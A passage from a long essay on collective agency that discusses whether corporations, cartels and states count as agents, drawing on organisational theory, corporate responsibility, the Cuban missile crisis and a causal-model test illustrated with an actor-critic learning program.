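Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that a corporation meets the definition of an agent in Russell and Norvig's computer science textbook, because it receives information from its environment and acts on that environment. It also stores knowledge, some in databases and memos but most in the minds and skills of its staff. It draws some inferences by following set business procedures. In other cases, one person reaches a decision, and the appropriate colleagues check it against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it. Corporations that fail to protect their wealth tend to disappear, so Kuipers thinks selection gives the remaining ones a drive to survive.

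Kuipers regards a tiny company as practically indistinguishable from the people who created it, but a large one as an agent distinct from even its most powerful member. His evidence is that Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Strictly speaking, the board backed the chief executive in removing Jobs from the division he ran, and Jobs resigned a few months later, but the example still shows that Apple and Jobs were not the same agent.

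The Apple example proves less than Kuipers needs. If three of four flatmates throw the fourth out, they don't become a new agent by doing so. To show that Apple was also distinct from its remaining managers, Kuipers would have to find a goal that Apple kept after they left. Kuipers anticipates this objection and argues that office politics can be how a company decides, just as competing signals between neurons can settle which response wins. But managers, unlike neurons, have their own strategies, so Moen's point about the judges applies here too.

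Kuipers also denies that a corporation is a person in the ordinary sense. He doubts that it is conscious, and without feelings such as shame and guilt it can't have a conscience. He would rather call it a "legal agent" than a "legal person".

### Several targets and no common measure

Richard Cyert and James March studied companies for *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) and found that they have several goals, whereas economics textbooks usually give them only one, profit. Production managers want long, steady runs of the same product, sales staff want to deliver whatever customers order, and those who watch costs want less stock in the warehouse. Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree, and they identify two habits that let it function anyway.

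The first is to turn goals into separate targets. Cyert and March's firm accepts a plan *x* if *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *a*ᵢ for every goal *i*, where *g*ᵢ(*x*) measures the plan's success at that goal and *a*ᵢ is a level that the coalition finds acceptable. The firm gives its goals no weights, unlike ant colonies, which sometimes weigh goals against each other when they score nests. Suppose the targets are a profit of 8 million dollars and 20 per cent of the market. The firm would accept a plan expected to bring 9 million and 21 per cent, and stop looking for others. It would reject a plan expected to bring 14 million and 19 per cent, although that plan might be better under some weighting of the two goals.

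The other habit is to attend to goals in turn. A firm under pressure both to smooth production and to satisfy customers is likely to keep production steady until complaints pile up, then rush out special orders until costs get out of hand. It switches to whichever goal has fallen below its target, which at least partly explains the mystery of goal-switching in *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*.

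The conflict stays half resolved because nobody compares the two demands directly. Cyert and March think that firms can tolerate this because they have slack, such as spare stock or higher pay than they need to keep people. When a bad year uses up the slack, old conflicts return. Gulf's uranium business contained a potential conflict of this kind. Its mines gained from high prices, but another division bought uranium on the open market. That division could gain from the cartel only on purchases whose price it had already fixed, such as a 1973 contract with an Exxon subsidiary for six million pounds. According to Infante, the market price rose to about six times the contract price within five years.

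Cyert and March also tested how well simple routines could predict behaviour. In one department of a large store, the buyer priced standard goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $3.00 sold for $4.95. A computer model built from such rules predicted about 95 per cent of nearly 200 prices to the penny. Under the test Orseau and colleagues proposed, the department would look like a device when it priced goods this way. Attributing a goal to the department helps more in explaining why staff began searching for a remedy when sales fell below target.

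The firms Cyert and March studied were good at switching between goals but poor at ranking them, so they only partly qualify as complex agents if such agents must rank their goals, trade them off and switch between them. But Cyert and March studied only a few firms closely, and a firm with one dominant owner may well rank its goals more consistently.

### Five jobs that a company has to get done

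Beer's viable system model, set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), shows how a company's parts might be arranged so that it can pursue several goals without falling apart. Beer distinguished five functions, which he called systems. In a company that mines uranium and makes reactor fuel, they might look like this.

| System | Job | In the uranium company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | The mine digs ore and the plant turns it into fuel |
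| 2 | Coordinate | A shared timetable keeps deliveries from swinging between glut and shortage |
| 3 | Control | Managers divide money and staff between mine and plant, and check how they are doing |
| 4 | Look ahead | Analysts watch prices, rivals and new laws |
| 5 | Set policy | The board decides what the company is for |

Systems 3 and 4 are likely to clash. Managers responsible for this year's output want another drill, while analysts who expect the price to collapse want to spend the money on something else. Beer gave System 5 the job of balancing the two. Cyert and March's firms, by contrast, usually deal with immediate problems before future ones.

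The model also applies inside each part. The mine is one of the company's operating units and has its own drilling crews, a rota, a manager, a geologist who looks for the next seam and a policy on what to dig. Beer insisted that the same five functions describe a work team, a division and the whole company. That comes close to Kulveit's requirement that a theory represent agents at every level as the same type of object. But Beer's model describes only functions and the channels between them. It has no formula for deriving the company's goals from those of its divisions, so it doesn't solve the problem of goal aggregation.

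The five functions are also easy to find in almost any organisation after the fact, and even a single shopkeeper can perform all of them. The model is more useful for diagnosing problems, such as when a company controls its current business very well but has nobody responsible for noticing that customers are leaving.

### A nexus of contracts

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling argue that a company is nothing more than individuals and the arrangements among them. They describe most organisations as "legal fictions" that serve as a nexus, or connecting point, for contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders each have an agreement with the company, so they don't need separate agreements with one another. Jensen and Meckling compare the firm's behaviour to a market's, and think that asking what a firm wants is as misleading as asking what the wheat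 market wants.

They use the word "agent" in a different sense from Pettit's, for someone who acts on another's behalf. A manager is the shareholders' agent, and agency costs arise because the manager has interests of her own. Suppose that a manager can spend company money on a grand office. Spending *F* is worth 2√*F* to her, with both amounts in units of $10,000. If she owns a fraction *α* of the shares, the spending costs her only *αF*, so she chooses *F* to maximise

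2√*F* − *αF*,

which gives *F* = 1/*α*². As sole owner (*α* = 1), she spends $10,000 on something worth $20,000 to her. If she sells half the shares to raise money, she spends $40,000 on something worth only $40,000 to her, because the new shareholders pay half the bill. Her net benefit from the office, counting the whole cost, has fallen from $10,000 to nothing.

Investors who foresee this will offer less for the shares, so she bears the loss herself when she sells. She would therefore gain by spending anything up to $10,000 on audits or binding promises that keep her to the modest office. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on such guarantees, and whatever loss remains. This lets them explain a good deal about audits and share options without assuming that the firm has a goal.

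### When managers and owners disagree

The accounts differ most clearly when managers and shareholders want different things. Suppose a rival offers to buy a company's shares for 30 per cent more than the market price. The shareholders want to sell, but the managers want to refuse because they expect to lose their jobs if the sale goes through.

For Jensen and Meckling, the outcome depends on incentives and on who has the power to stop whom. The managers would be expected to resist a sale as far as the shareholders and the courts let them, and to resist less if their contracts give them a large payment after it. On this view, there is nothing more to learn about what the company wants once these facts are known.

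On French's account, the company refuses the offer if the board follows its procedures and has a reason that fits company policy, such as that the buyer would close the laboratories on which the company's strategy depends. If the directors only want to save their jobs, the refusal is theirs and not the company's. This classifies the outcome but doesn't predict it. But if, as French claims, the decision structure dilutes private motives, we can predict that managers with different motives and pay will mostly continue the old policy.

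Pettit's account suggests that the company will keep its pledges, such as those to lenders, even when its present managers and owners would both gain by breaking them. A contract theorist would expect the same if lenders can sue, so only pledges that no court enforces could distinguish the two views. On Cyert and March's account, neither managers nor shareholders win outright. The managers might cut some organizational slack and raise the dividend until enough shareholders are satisfied, then return to what they were doing.

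American courts have drawn on both ways of thinking. Kuipers describes two decisions from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In 1985 the state's supreme court held that a board could fight a takeover that threatened corporate policy or effectiveness, if its response was reasonable. The board could consider the interests of creditors, customers, employees and the community as well as those of shareholders. In 1986 the court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board's duty is to get shareholders the highest price.

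In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who had worked at more than one large American company. Managers took habits with them, such as a taste for acquisitions or for borrowing. But lasting differences between the companies remained, and Bertrand and Schoar measured the managers' habits on top of these. Boards may also have hired managers whose habits suited a change they already wanted. The results suggest that a company's policies depend partly, but not entirely, on its current managers.

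### Persons in law that are hardly agents, and the reverse

None of this depends on a company being a legal person. Legal personhood allows an entity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, regards the rights that come with it as derivative. They are justified if they serve the interests of people, and perhaps of animals. In his view, a company has no further claim to them, because it has no experiences and so doesn't matter for its own sake.

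A shell company shows that something can be a legal person with almost no agency. A businessman might set one up to hold a flat, with no staff or premises and a sole director who signs whatever he sends her. The company owns the flat, and a tenant could sue it. But it has no view of the property market, and its owner can change any aim it has at any time. On List's conditions for agency, it is like the table-top robot under radio control. Kuipers mentions that people create such "dummy" corporations to hide who is responsible, and his own term "legal agent" would be as misleading for them as "legal person".

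The uranium cartel, a secret agreement between companies and governments, is closer to the opposite case. Its members, who called it "the Club", seem never to have incorporated it. Yet Time describes a headquarters in Paris with a paid secretariat, a policy committee, an operating committee and detailed rules. Members had to tell the secretariat about any possible order they heard of from a country such as Japan. The cartel then chose one member to bid at a set price and another to bid higher and lose, to make the contest look genuine. When Gulf's subsidiary tried to take a deal promised to an Australian company, the cartel ordered the subsidiary to buy 300 tons of uranium from that company as a penalty.

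This meets Pettit's demand for flexibility, because the procedures worked for orders that nobody had foreseen. Infante quotes the minutes of a September 1972 meeting, which record a discussion of how to eliminate competition "if the club was to survive as a viable entity". If companies are agents, the cartel was also a composite agent at more than one level, since it contained companies that contained people. Lawful groups can be in the same position. In England, a sports club can have a constitution, a budget and an elected committee without being a legal person. Trustees then usually hold its ground for the members.

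### Who is responsible for a sinking ferry

The difference between legal status and agency becomes urgent when a company does harm. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and sank soon afterwards, killing almost two hundred people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked, and managers had turned down captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial in 1990 because they couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty of it.

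List discusses this case because the blame that individuals received seems too small for the harm. He is careful about what follows from that. A gap in responsibility may be regrettable, but this doesn't prove that a company must be there to fill it. If a crowd stampedes through an unforeseeable coincidence and nobody has done wrong, nobody is responsible, and the crowd isn't either. A company can be responsible only if it meets three conditions:

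- it is a moral agent, meaning an agent that can judge its choices right or wrong and be guided by those judgments;
- it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it;
- it has freedom and control over what it chooses.

List thinks that a well-organised company can meet all three. Its procedures can include an ethical review whose verdict binds the managers. It can gather information at least as well as an individual. It can also reject an available safer option, and that decision can come from its own procedures rather than from an accident in one department.

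*Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility*, by Garrett (1989), names the view that companies sometimes bear responsibility that we cannot pass on to individuals, even in principle. The natural objection is that a company acts only through its members, so any blame must belong to them. List accepts that a company's actions depend entirely on its members' contributions, but not that this makes the actions theirs. We don't blame a person's muscles or visual cortex for her actions, even though her actions depend on them.

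The comparison isn't decisive, since a manager, unlike a visual cortex, can know better. List has a stronger argument from voting. A vote on the premises can commit a group to an outcome that every member opposes, as it did with the three workers and their pay rise. If only those who supported an outcome were responsible for it, nobody would be responsible for that one. A board can reach a harmful decision in the same way. But the argument works only if responsibility for an outcome depends on having supported it. An individualist can reply that each member knew the procedure and chose to take part in it.

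Salviato develops a fuller individualist answer in a doctoral thesis. On this view, people can be responsible for direct involvement in wrongdoing and can also have a structural responsibility that comes from their place in the company. In the ferry case, structural responsibility would cover directors who never made sure that somebody was in charge of safety. List also holds founders, directors and managers responsible for the roles they knowingly play, but he sees no reason why their shares of responsibility should always add up to the whole.

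The ferry company is an awkward example for List. If it was sloppy from top to bottom, it may have had no procedure for noticing that it was doing wrong, in which case it was not a moral agent and was not responsible. List accepts this possibility but says that such a company should never have been allowed to run ferries. He proposes that powerful organisations should have to show they are fit to bear responsibility before they get a charter or licence. Under a British act of 2007, by contrast, a court can convict a company of manslaughter for a gross failure in how its senior managers organised its work, even if no individual manager is guilty of the crime.

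The individualist answer works best while the people who designed the faulty arrangements are still there to blame. It is weaker when they have died or retired and each of their successors has done a badly designed job reasonably well. An individualist must then treat the resulting deaths as an accident, even though the company may have had the information and the money to prevent them.

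## The state: one actor or many offices

In October 1962 the United States wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba. This could mean that President Kennedy wanted it, that most Americans did, that the government had announced it, or that American officials, ships and aircraft would act to bring it about. All four were true, so it didn't matter which was meant. But they soon diverged over American missiles in Turkey. On 27 October Kennedy's brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador that these would be removed within months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. The government publicly denied any deal, and most Americans knew nothing of it for years. Whether the United States wanted to remove the missiles that evening depends on whose wishes, words or conduct count as the country's.

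### The actor and its authors

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a crowd becomes one person when all its members authorise the same representative. He calls someone who speaks or acts for others an artificial person. Borrowing from the theatre, he calls the representative the actor and the people who authorised him the authors, who own whatever he does in their name. For Hobbes, the unity belongs to the representative, not to the crowd. If the sovereign declares a war that half the subjects oppose, the whole commonwealth is at war, and every subject is an author of the declaration.

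This explains how millions of people who disagree can act as one, but it sets a low standard for being a person. Hobbes lets an overseer represent a bridge, for instance to obtain money for its upkeep, even though a bridge wants nothing. His account also relies on the representative being consistent. Robert Kennedy and the officials who denied his promise all had the president's authority, so on Hobbes's account the United States both made the deal and denied making it.

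### Wendt's case for real states

Scholars of international relations routinely write about what states believe, fear and want. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, observes that most of them, when pressed, say that states only behave as if they were persons. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism* notes that they often defend the habit as the economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions, by arguing that it produces hypotheses that the evidence supports.

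Wendt thinks this leaves the success unexplained. He argues, as List does for groups in general, that such success is a reason to think state persons are real. His main claim is that states are intentional, meaning they have a lasting identity, beliefs, desires and the ability to choose. He doesn't claim they are persons in every sense.

His opponents hold that a group's intention is nothing more than its members' matching intentions, together with their knowledge that the others share them. Wendt collects five objections to this view:

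- It is circular. The people whose intentions are supposed to replace the state's are its citizens, and nobody can be a citizen without a state.
- A group can intend something that no member intends, because members may go along out of solidarity, under pressure or because a rule binds them.
- An intention can survive a change of members. The American intention to invade Iraq didn't depend much on which particular officials held it.
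- No individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone.
- People can intend only what they control, and no individual controls what a whole group does.

The last two points aren't enough to show that a group is an agent of the kind Wendt has in mind, since three people can carry a piano that none of them could carry alone without becoming one. The point about changing members is more useful because it can be checked. To end the crisis, Kennedy gave an assurance that the United States wouldn't invade Cuba, but it was never written into a treaty. In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat asked whether the assurance still held. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, found no formal agreement in the files, but he and Nixon confirmed the understanding anyway. By then both Kennedys were dead, Khrushchev had lost power, and Nixon had long favoured a harder line on Cuba. The earlier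 promise would therefore have been a better guide to the answer than Nixon's opinions. But this is only one case, and Nixon had his own reasons for avoiding a quarrel.

Three scholars replied to Wendt's view of states in the same issue of the journal. Colin Wight agrees that states are real but thinks that only individuals have intentions, the position the five objections attack. Patrick Jackson argues that social practices make someone a person. Wendt answers that medieval courts tried animals, with juries and punishments, but the animals still couldn't understand the proceedings, so something inside the creature must matter too. Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, objects to treating the state as a living thing with a self. Wendt concedes that a state isn't strictly an organism, because its citizens can outlive it, and compares it to a beehive instead. He adds that thinking of the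 state this way needn't take its borders for granted, since living things have to keep producing their boundaries.

A later reply, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), criticizes Wendt for neglecting the ethical side of personhood. It also questions whether any real state is the perfect corporate agent he describes, and suggests that such a state would warrant suspicion. This doesn't refute Wendt, since no human is a perfect agent either, but it raises the question of how imperfect a state can be and still count as an agent.

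Wendt does not go so far as to say that states are conscious. He argues that when a state is "angry", individuals feel the anger, so if everything is physical, the state has no experience of its own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same assumption in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists usually think that a brain is conscious because of how its parts process information, respond to the world and keep track of the whole. They would presumably accept that an alien could be conscious even if its brain were spread over detached limbs that signalled to each other with light. The people of the United States also exchange enormous amounts of information, react together to threats and monitor the country's condition, so it seems mere prejudice to deny that the country is conscious because its parts are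 scattered.

Whether the United States is conscious makes no difference to what one should have expected it to do about the missiles. The table-top robot would set the same bottles upright whether or not it felt anything. A state can likewise be an agent without being conscious, and showing that it was conscious wouldn't show that it had a coherent policy.

### Three readings of a chess game

Wendt's argument from success needs a comparison, because treating a state as one actor might work fairly well while another approach works better. The political scientist Graham Allison supplied the best-known comparison in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). He imagines someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The watcher would naturally assume that each side has one player with a plan for winning, although several organisations might each be moving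 pieces by fixed procedures, or several players might share control and bargain over every move.

| Model | Who acts | How to explain an action |
|---|---|---|
| I. Rational policy | The nation, as a single chooser | Find the goal that the action served best |
| II. Organisational process | Loosely allied organisations, with leaders on top | Find the routines that produced it |
| III. Bureaucratic politics | Officials with unequal power | Find out who wanted what, and who won or compromised |

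Each model also offers a way to predict what a state will do. Under Model I, a nation is less likely to choose an option if its expected consequences get worse. Under Model II, an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Under Model III, an official's position on an issue depends on the office they hold ("where you stand depends on where you sit"), so an admiral will probably find fault with the air force's new bomber.

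### Why the missiles went to Cuba

Model I analysts tried to infer the Soviet goal from the details of the deployment. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, whose account Allison uses as an example, pointed out that Moscow was sending costly intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones. Fewer medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba, so Horelick and Rush concluded that Moscow wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons.

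This reading couldn't explain why the Soviet troops hid the sites so badly. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Allison suggested that the construction crews were following routine. They built the sites as they would have in the Soviet Union, where they hadn't needed camouflage, and American analysts recognised the layout. Model III could explain little at the time, because outsiders could only guess who had argued for what in the Kremlin.

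Soviet records that became available in the 1990s changed the explanation of why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. In *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali describe Khrushchev personally pressing the plan on his colleagues, with the defence of Cuba as a serious motive alongside the nuclear balance. The Soviet force also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, suited to fighting off an invasion, which American officials hadn't known about. So the deployment had at least two goals, and the search for a single best-fitting goal had wrongly ruled one out. Soviet participants also recalled that a survey party had assured Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. If so, some of the carelessness came from Khrushchev's false belief, and a single actor can have false beliefs too.

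### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

Kennedy's advisers considered six kinds of response, from doing nothing to invading. Under Model I, the blockade was the sensible middle course. It showed resolve and left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a clash in the Caribbean, where the United States was much stronger.

Yet most of the advisers, and Kennedy himself, had at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. According to Allison, the air force adapted an existing plan for a large attack on Cuba, and the result also covered airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. Its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so its planners assumed that they would have to bomb widely. But moving and reassembling a missile took six days. Officials discovered this only in the second week, and then added a smaller strike to the options. Model II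 can explain why the option Kennedy wanted was missing in the first week, whereas a model with one well-informed chooser can't.

In Model III, Kennedy was also weighing the people who gave the advice. In Allison's account, the men he trusted most, including his brother and the defence secretary Robert McNamara, united behind the blockade, and he grew more wary of bombing because of who favoured it. McNamara fits poorly with the slogan that where people stand depends on where they sit, since he ran the armed forces but argued against his own generals.

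Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published extensive transcripts in 1997. They show that on 27 October he argued, against most of his advisers, for a trade involving the missiles in Turkey. Allison's Model I account had listed this trade among the rejected options, on the grounds that the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions. Only a handful of officials knew about the private promise. One of them, Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir when he edited it. Members of the government had therefore edited some of the evidence that made it look like a single consistent actor.

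### Who shot down the U-2

On the same day, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Several of Kennedy's advisers took this as a deliberate escalation by Moscow, which was puzzling because Khrushchev had just offered terms. According to later Soviet testimony, two generals in Cuba gave the order without consulting Moscow when they couldn't reach their commander. The Soviet defence minister afterwards told them they had been too hasty.

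Model I fails here because the Soviet leadership neither chose the act nor wanted it. Model II explains more, because air-defence crews who expect an attack prepare to fire at aircraft, but no routine forced the generals to give the order. Model III doesn't apply because there was no bargaining. The best explanation is what the two generals on the spot believed and feared.

Model I works better for the Soviet ships that were carrying arms to Cuba. Kennedy announced the blockade on the evening of 22 October, and within hours ships scattered across the Atlantic began to respond, the most important of them turning back on Khrushchev's orders. In *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs worked out from ships' positions that these had turned back about a day before Kennedy's advisers heard, on 24 October, that ships had stopped short of the blockade. They were hundreds of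 miles away when the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, remarked that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other had blinked. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of response to a change in likely consequences in an agent, although here it might show only that Khrushchev was an agent and that his captains obeyed him.

Scholars have criticised Allison's models as well as his facts. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three and concluded that each needs substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book doesn't explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. Model I has the same weakness as Moen's account of the judges, because the analyst can choose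 the goal after seeing the action. The models can also be compatible, since a person with habits and conflicting wishes is still an agent, and the same could be true of a government. In the crisis, the Soviet Union behaved most like one agent when Khrushchev had time to decide and could communicate directly with the people involved, and least like one when a few officers had only minutes to decide.

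### When an act is the state's in law

International lawyers can't leave the matter as open as that, because somebody may have to pay for the damage. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility that includes rules for deciding whose act something is. Three of the rules cover most ordinary cases:

- **Organs (Article 4).** Whatever a state organ does in that capacity is the state's act. Organs include parliaments, courts, ministries and local police, at any rank.
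- **Excess of authority (Article 7).** This remains true if the official exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions, as long as he is acting in his official capacity.
- **Private persons (Article 8).** What private people do is the state's act if they are in fact following its instructions or acting under its direction or control.

Under these rules, the Soviet Union shot down the U-2, regardless of what Khrushchev wanted. The principle can extend even to crimes by officers. During the Mexican Revolution, Mexican officers demanded money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to a barracks when he refused, and had him shot. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it.

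No aim of Mexico's explains Caire's murder, so attribution can't be a test of agency. It can fail in the other direction too. In the 1980s the United States trained, armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Their campaign plainly served an American goal. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat their abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua hadn't shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. (The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels.)

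Under Article 10, if rebels win a civil war and become the new government, their conduct during the war counts as the state's, even though they were fighting the state's army at the time. Studying their attacks would not show what the state was trying to achieve.

The rules make sense as a way of assigning responsibility. If disobedience were an excuse, a government would benefit from losing control of its soldiers. But the rules presuppose that there is a state and that its own law, at least to begin with, identifies its organs, so they can't explain what makes those organs parts of a single agent.

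### Where a state ends

A state's members live far apart, and most of them also belong to families, firms, churches and parties. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, proposes a way to tell where a group agent begins and ends. He takes it from enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that understands agents as systems that keep themselves going, as living things do. There are two conditions:

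- **Operational closure.** The group's processes produce and sustain one another. In the simplest case, *A* sustains *B*, *B* sustains *C*, and *C* sustains *A*.
- **Precariousness.** Each process would stop or run down without the support of the others.

A plant's roots, stem and leaves meet both conditions. The sun isn't part of the plant, because it sustains the leaves but they don't sustain it. A crystal keeps its form without doing anything, so it isn't precarious. Lewis-Martin's example of a group that qualifies is a university, where teaching, research, enrolment and payroll all depend on one another. Two people who agree to paint their house together don't qualify, because one can carry on if the other gets hurt.

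The idea seems to apply to states, though he doesn't discuss them. The tax office pays the soldiers and judges. The soldiers hold the territory in which the tax office works, and the judges enforce its demands. If tax collection stopped for good, the army and the courts would eventually fall apart.

This allows for overlapping membership, because the parts of the state are activities, not whole people. A customs officer's inspections are part of the state, while her singing may be part of a choir. If her union calls a strike, the state loses her inspections, but she doesn't have to move from one group to another.

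The state's outer boundary is harder to find. Lewis-Martin says that a firm's customers aren't part of the firm, yet he counts students as part of a university. Taxpayers could be counted as part of the state or as outside it. Their taxes sustain the state, and its roads and courts help sustain their earnings. The same reasoning can extend across borders, since Belgian customs offices and Dutch exporters also depend on each other, but nobody thinks this makes Belgium and the Netherlands one agent. Precariousness also comes in degrees. In 2010 and 2011, Belgium went 541 days without a fully empowered government, while caretaker ministers, courts and tax offices kept working.

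Closure also doesn't guarantee much agency. Lewis-Martin counts the rescuers on the beach as a group agent, because the human chain breaks if one lets go, although they lack the flexibility Pettit requires. Closure shows which activities depend on each other, but not whether the whole has goals it would pursue when circumstances change.

Wendt would draw the state's boundary around the people who share a story about who "we" are and whose practices sustain it. But an emigrant may love that story and pay taxes elsewhere, while a foreign nurse may keep a public hospital running without believing it. To predict what the state will do, it probably helps more to ask whose conduct changes when those authorised to speak for the state change their instructions. Customs officers, for example, charge a new tariff once it takes effect, whatever they think of the nation's history.

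### When the state comes apart

Hobbes published *Leviathan* after a civil war in which both sides had claimed to speak for England. In 1642 Parliament raised an army against Charles I in the name of "King and Parliament". Hobbes's single representative had become two, each with soldiers, revenue and a policy. The country as a whole no longer had a policy, but it now contained two fairly capable agents instead of one, so it would be misleading to say that agency had simply diminished. A civil war can resemble cutting a flatworm in two, which leaves two living worms.

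State collapse is different. When Somalia's central government fell in 1991, no successor could tax or command the whole country for many years, but other states still recognised Somalia. Wendt contrasts it with Taiwan, which has an effective government that most states don't recognise. The north-western region of Somaliland declared independence in the same year and built its own administration, army and currency, yet for more than three decades no member of the United Nations recognised it. Anyone predicting events at the port of Berbera needed to know what Somaliland's government wanted, even though Somalia held the seat at the United Nations.

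Many cases fall between a working state and no state, and an actor can be united for one purpose but divided for another. After 2014, Libya had rival governments in the east and west whose armed forces fought each other. For much of the conflict, the central bank in Tripoli kept paying public salaries in both parts of the country, including those of many fighters on opposite sides. Libya could reasonably be treated as one actor when predicting the next month's payroll, but had to be treated as at least two when predicting the fighting.

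## An actor with its critic, and five simulated countries: a causal test

An observer might treat Libya as one actor when predicting its payroll and as two when predicting its fighting, looking each time for the simplest description that still predicts correctly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this search into a formal test. A group counts as one agent if a model with a single agent in place of the members makes the same predictions as a model that includes each member, even after someone interferes with the system. *Agency from a causal perspective* already counts football teams and governments as goal-directed agents, but Jørgensen and colleagues say that earlier causal definitions formally covered only individuals.

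### Rules that respond to other rules

A causal model consists of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. A barometer's reading predicts storms, but no arrow runs from the reading to the storm, because moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. Researchers call an outside change like this an intervention.

Each variable also has a rule, or mechanism, for how it depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Suppose an umbrella seller looks at the weather forecast, sets a price and then sells umbrellas. The rule for sales describes how many people buy at each price. The rule for the price is the seller's policy. If someone swaps the price tag one afternoon, the price changes but her policy doesn't. If her customers become permanently poorer, the rule for sales changes, and she will probably change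 her policy in response.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent by this kind of response. Let *c* stand for the rules that everything else follows, and let *U* be a utility function. A part of the system is an agent with respect to *U* if, for every *c*, it follows a policy *π* that maximises

E[*U* | *π*, *c*],

the average utility it would get from that policy when everything else follows *c*. Economists call such a policy a best response. It isn't enough for the seller to charge the most profitable price today. She must also charge the most profitable price if her customers change, which makes the definition a close relative of Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test.

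So far, the definition counts everything as an agent. If *U* equals 7 whatever happens, every policy is a best response, so even a rock is an agent that achieves the highest possible *U*. Modelling the rock this way produces no false predictions, but no useful ones either. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would react differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other rules. The rock reacts the same way under all of them, so it doesn't qualify.

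This condition excludes things that never change their rule, but it doesn't exclude the constant utility itself. A river carries more water after the same rain once farmers upstream start clearing the forest. In a model with no variable for the forest, the river's rule has changed in response to the farmers' rule, so with a constant utility the river would count as a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues have a further check that would exclude it. They cut the supposed decision's effects on all other variables and see whether its rule still responds. The river's rule would still respond to the clearing, whereas the seller would have no reason to adjust a price that nobody saw.

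### When one agent can stand in for several

To test a group, one builds two models. The detailed model contains all the members, and the simple model has one agent in their place. One also needs a way of translating between the two, both for the values of the variables and for the interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that can be translated,

translation of (result of *y* in the detailed model) = result of (translation of *y*) in the simple model.

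Interfering with the members and then summarising the outcome must give the same answer as summarising the interference first and then using the simple model to work out the outcome. If the outcomes involve chance, the probabilities must agree. A strong abstraction also requires every possible change to the simple model to correspond to some change to the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the single agent in a valid simple model is a best responder with some goal.

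The first case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An actor-critic program has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is the negative of its squared error, so it is highest when the predictions are accurate. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal. The actor's utility can be high because the prediction is far too high, and the critic's utility can be at its maximum when the action reliably earns nothing, as long as the critic predicts this correctly.

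Suppose that such a program chooses between a calm headline and an alarming one, and that its reward is a click. The calm headline agitates 20 per cent of readers and the alarming one 80 per cent. Readers who stay calm click with probability 0.1, and agitated readers with probability 0.6. If headline *a* agitates a reader with probability *s*ₐ, and calm and agitated readers click with probabilities *r*₀ and *r*₁, the accurate prediction is

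*q*(*a*) = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁,

which is 0.20 for the calm headline and 0.50 for the alarming one. The actor picks the alarming one. Now suppose that readers change, so that calm ones click with probability 0.3 and agitated ones with probability 0.2. The critic's predictions become 0.28 and 0.22, and the actor switches to the calm headline.

A single agent that maximised clicks would have made the same choice both times. This holds for any values of *s* and *r*, because an accurate critic predicts the expected reward and the actor picks the largest prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part program.

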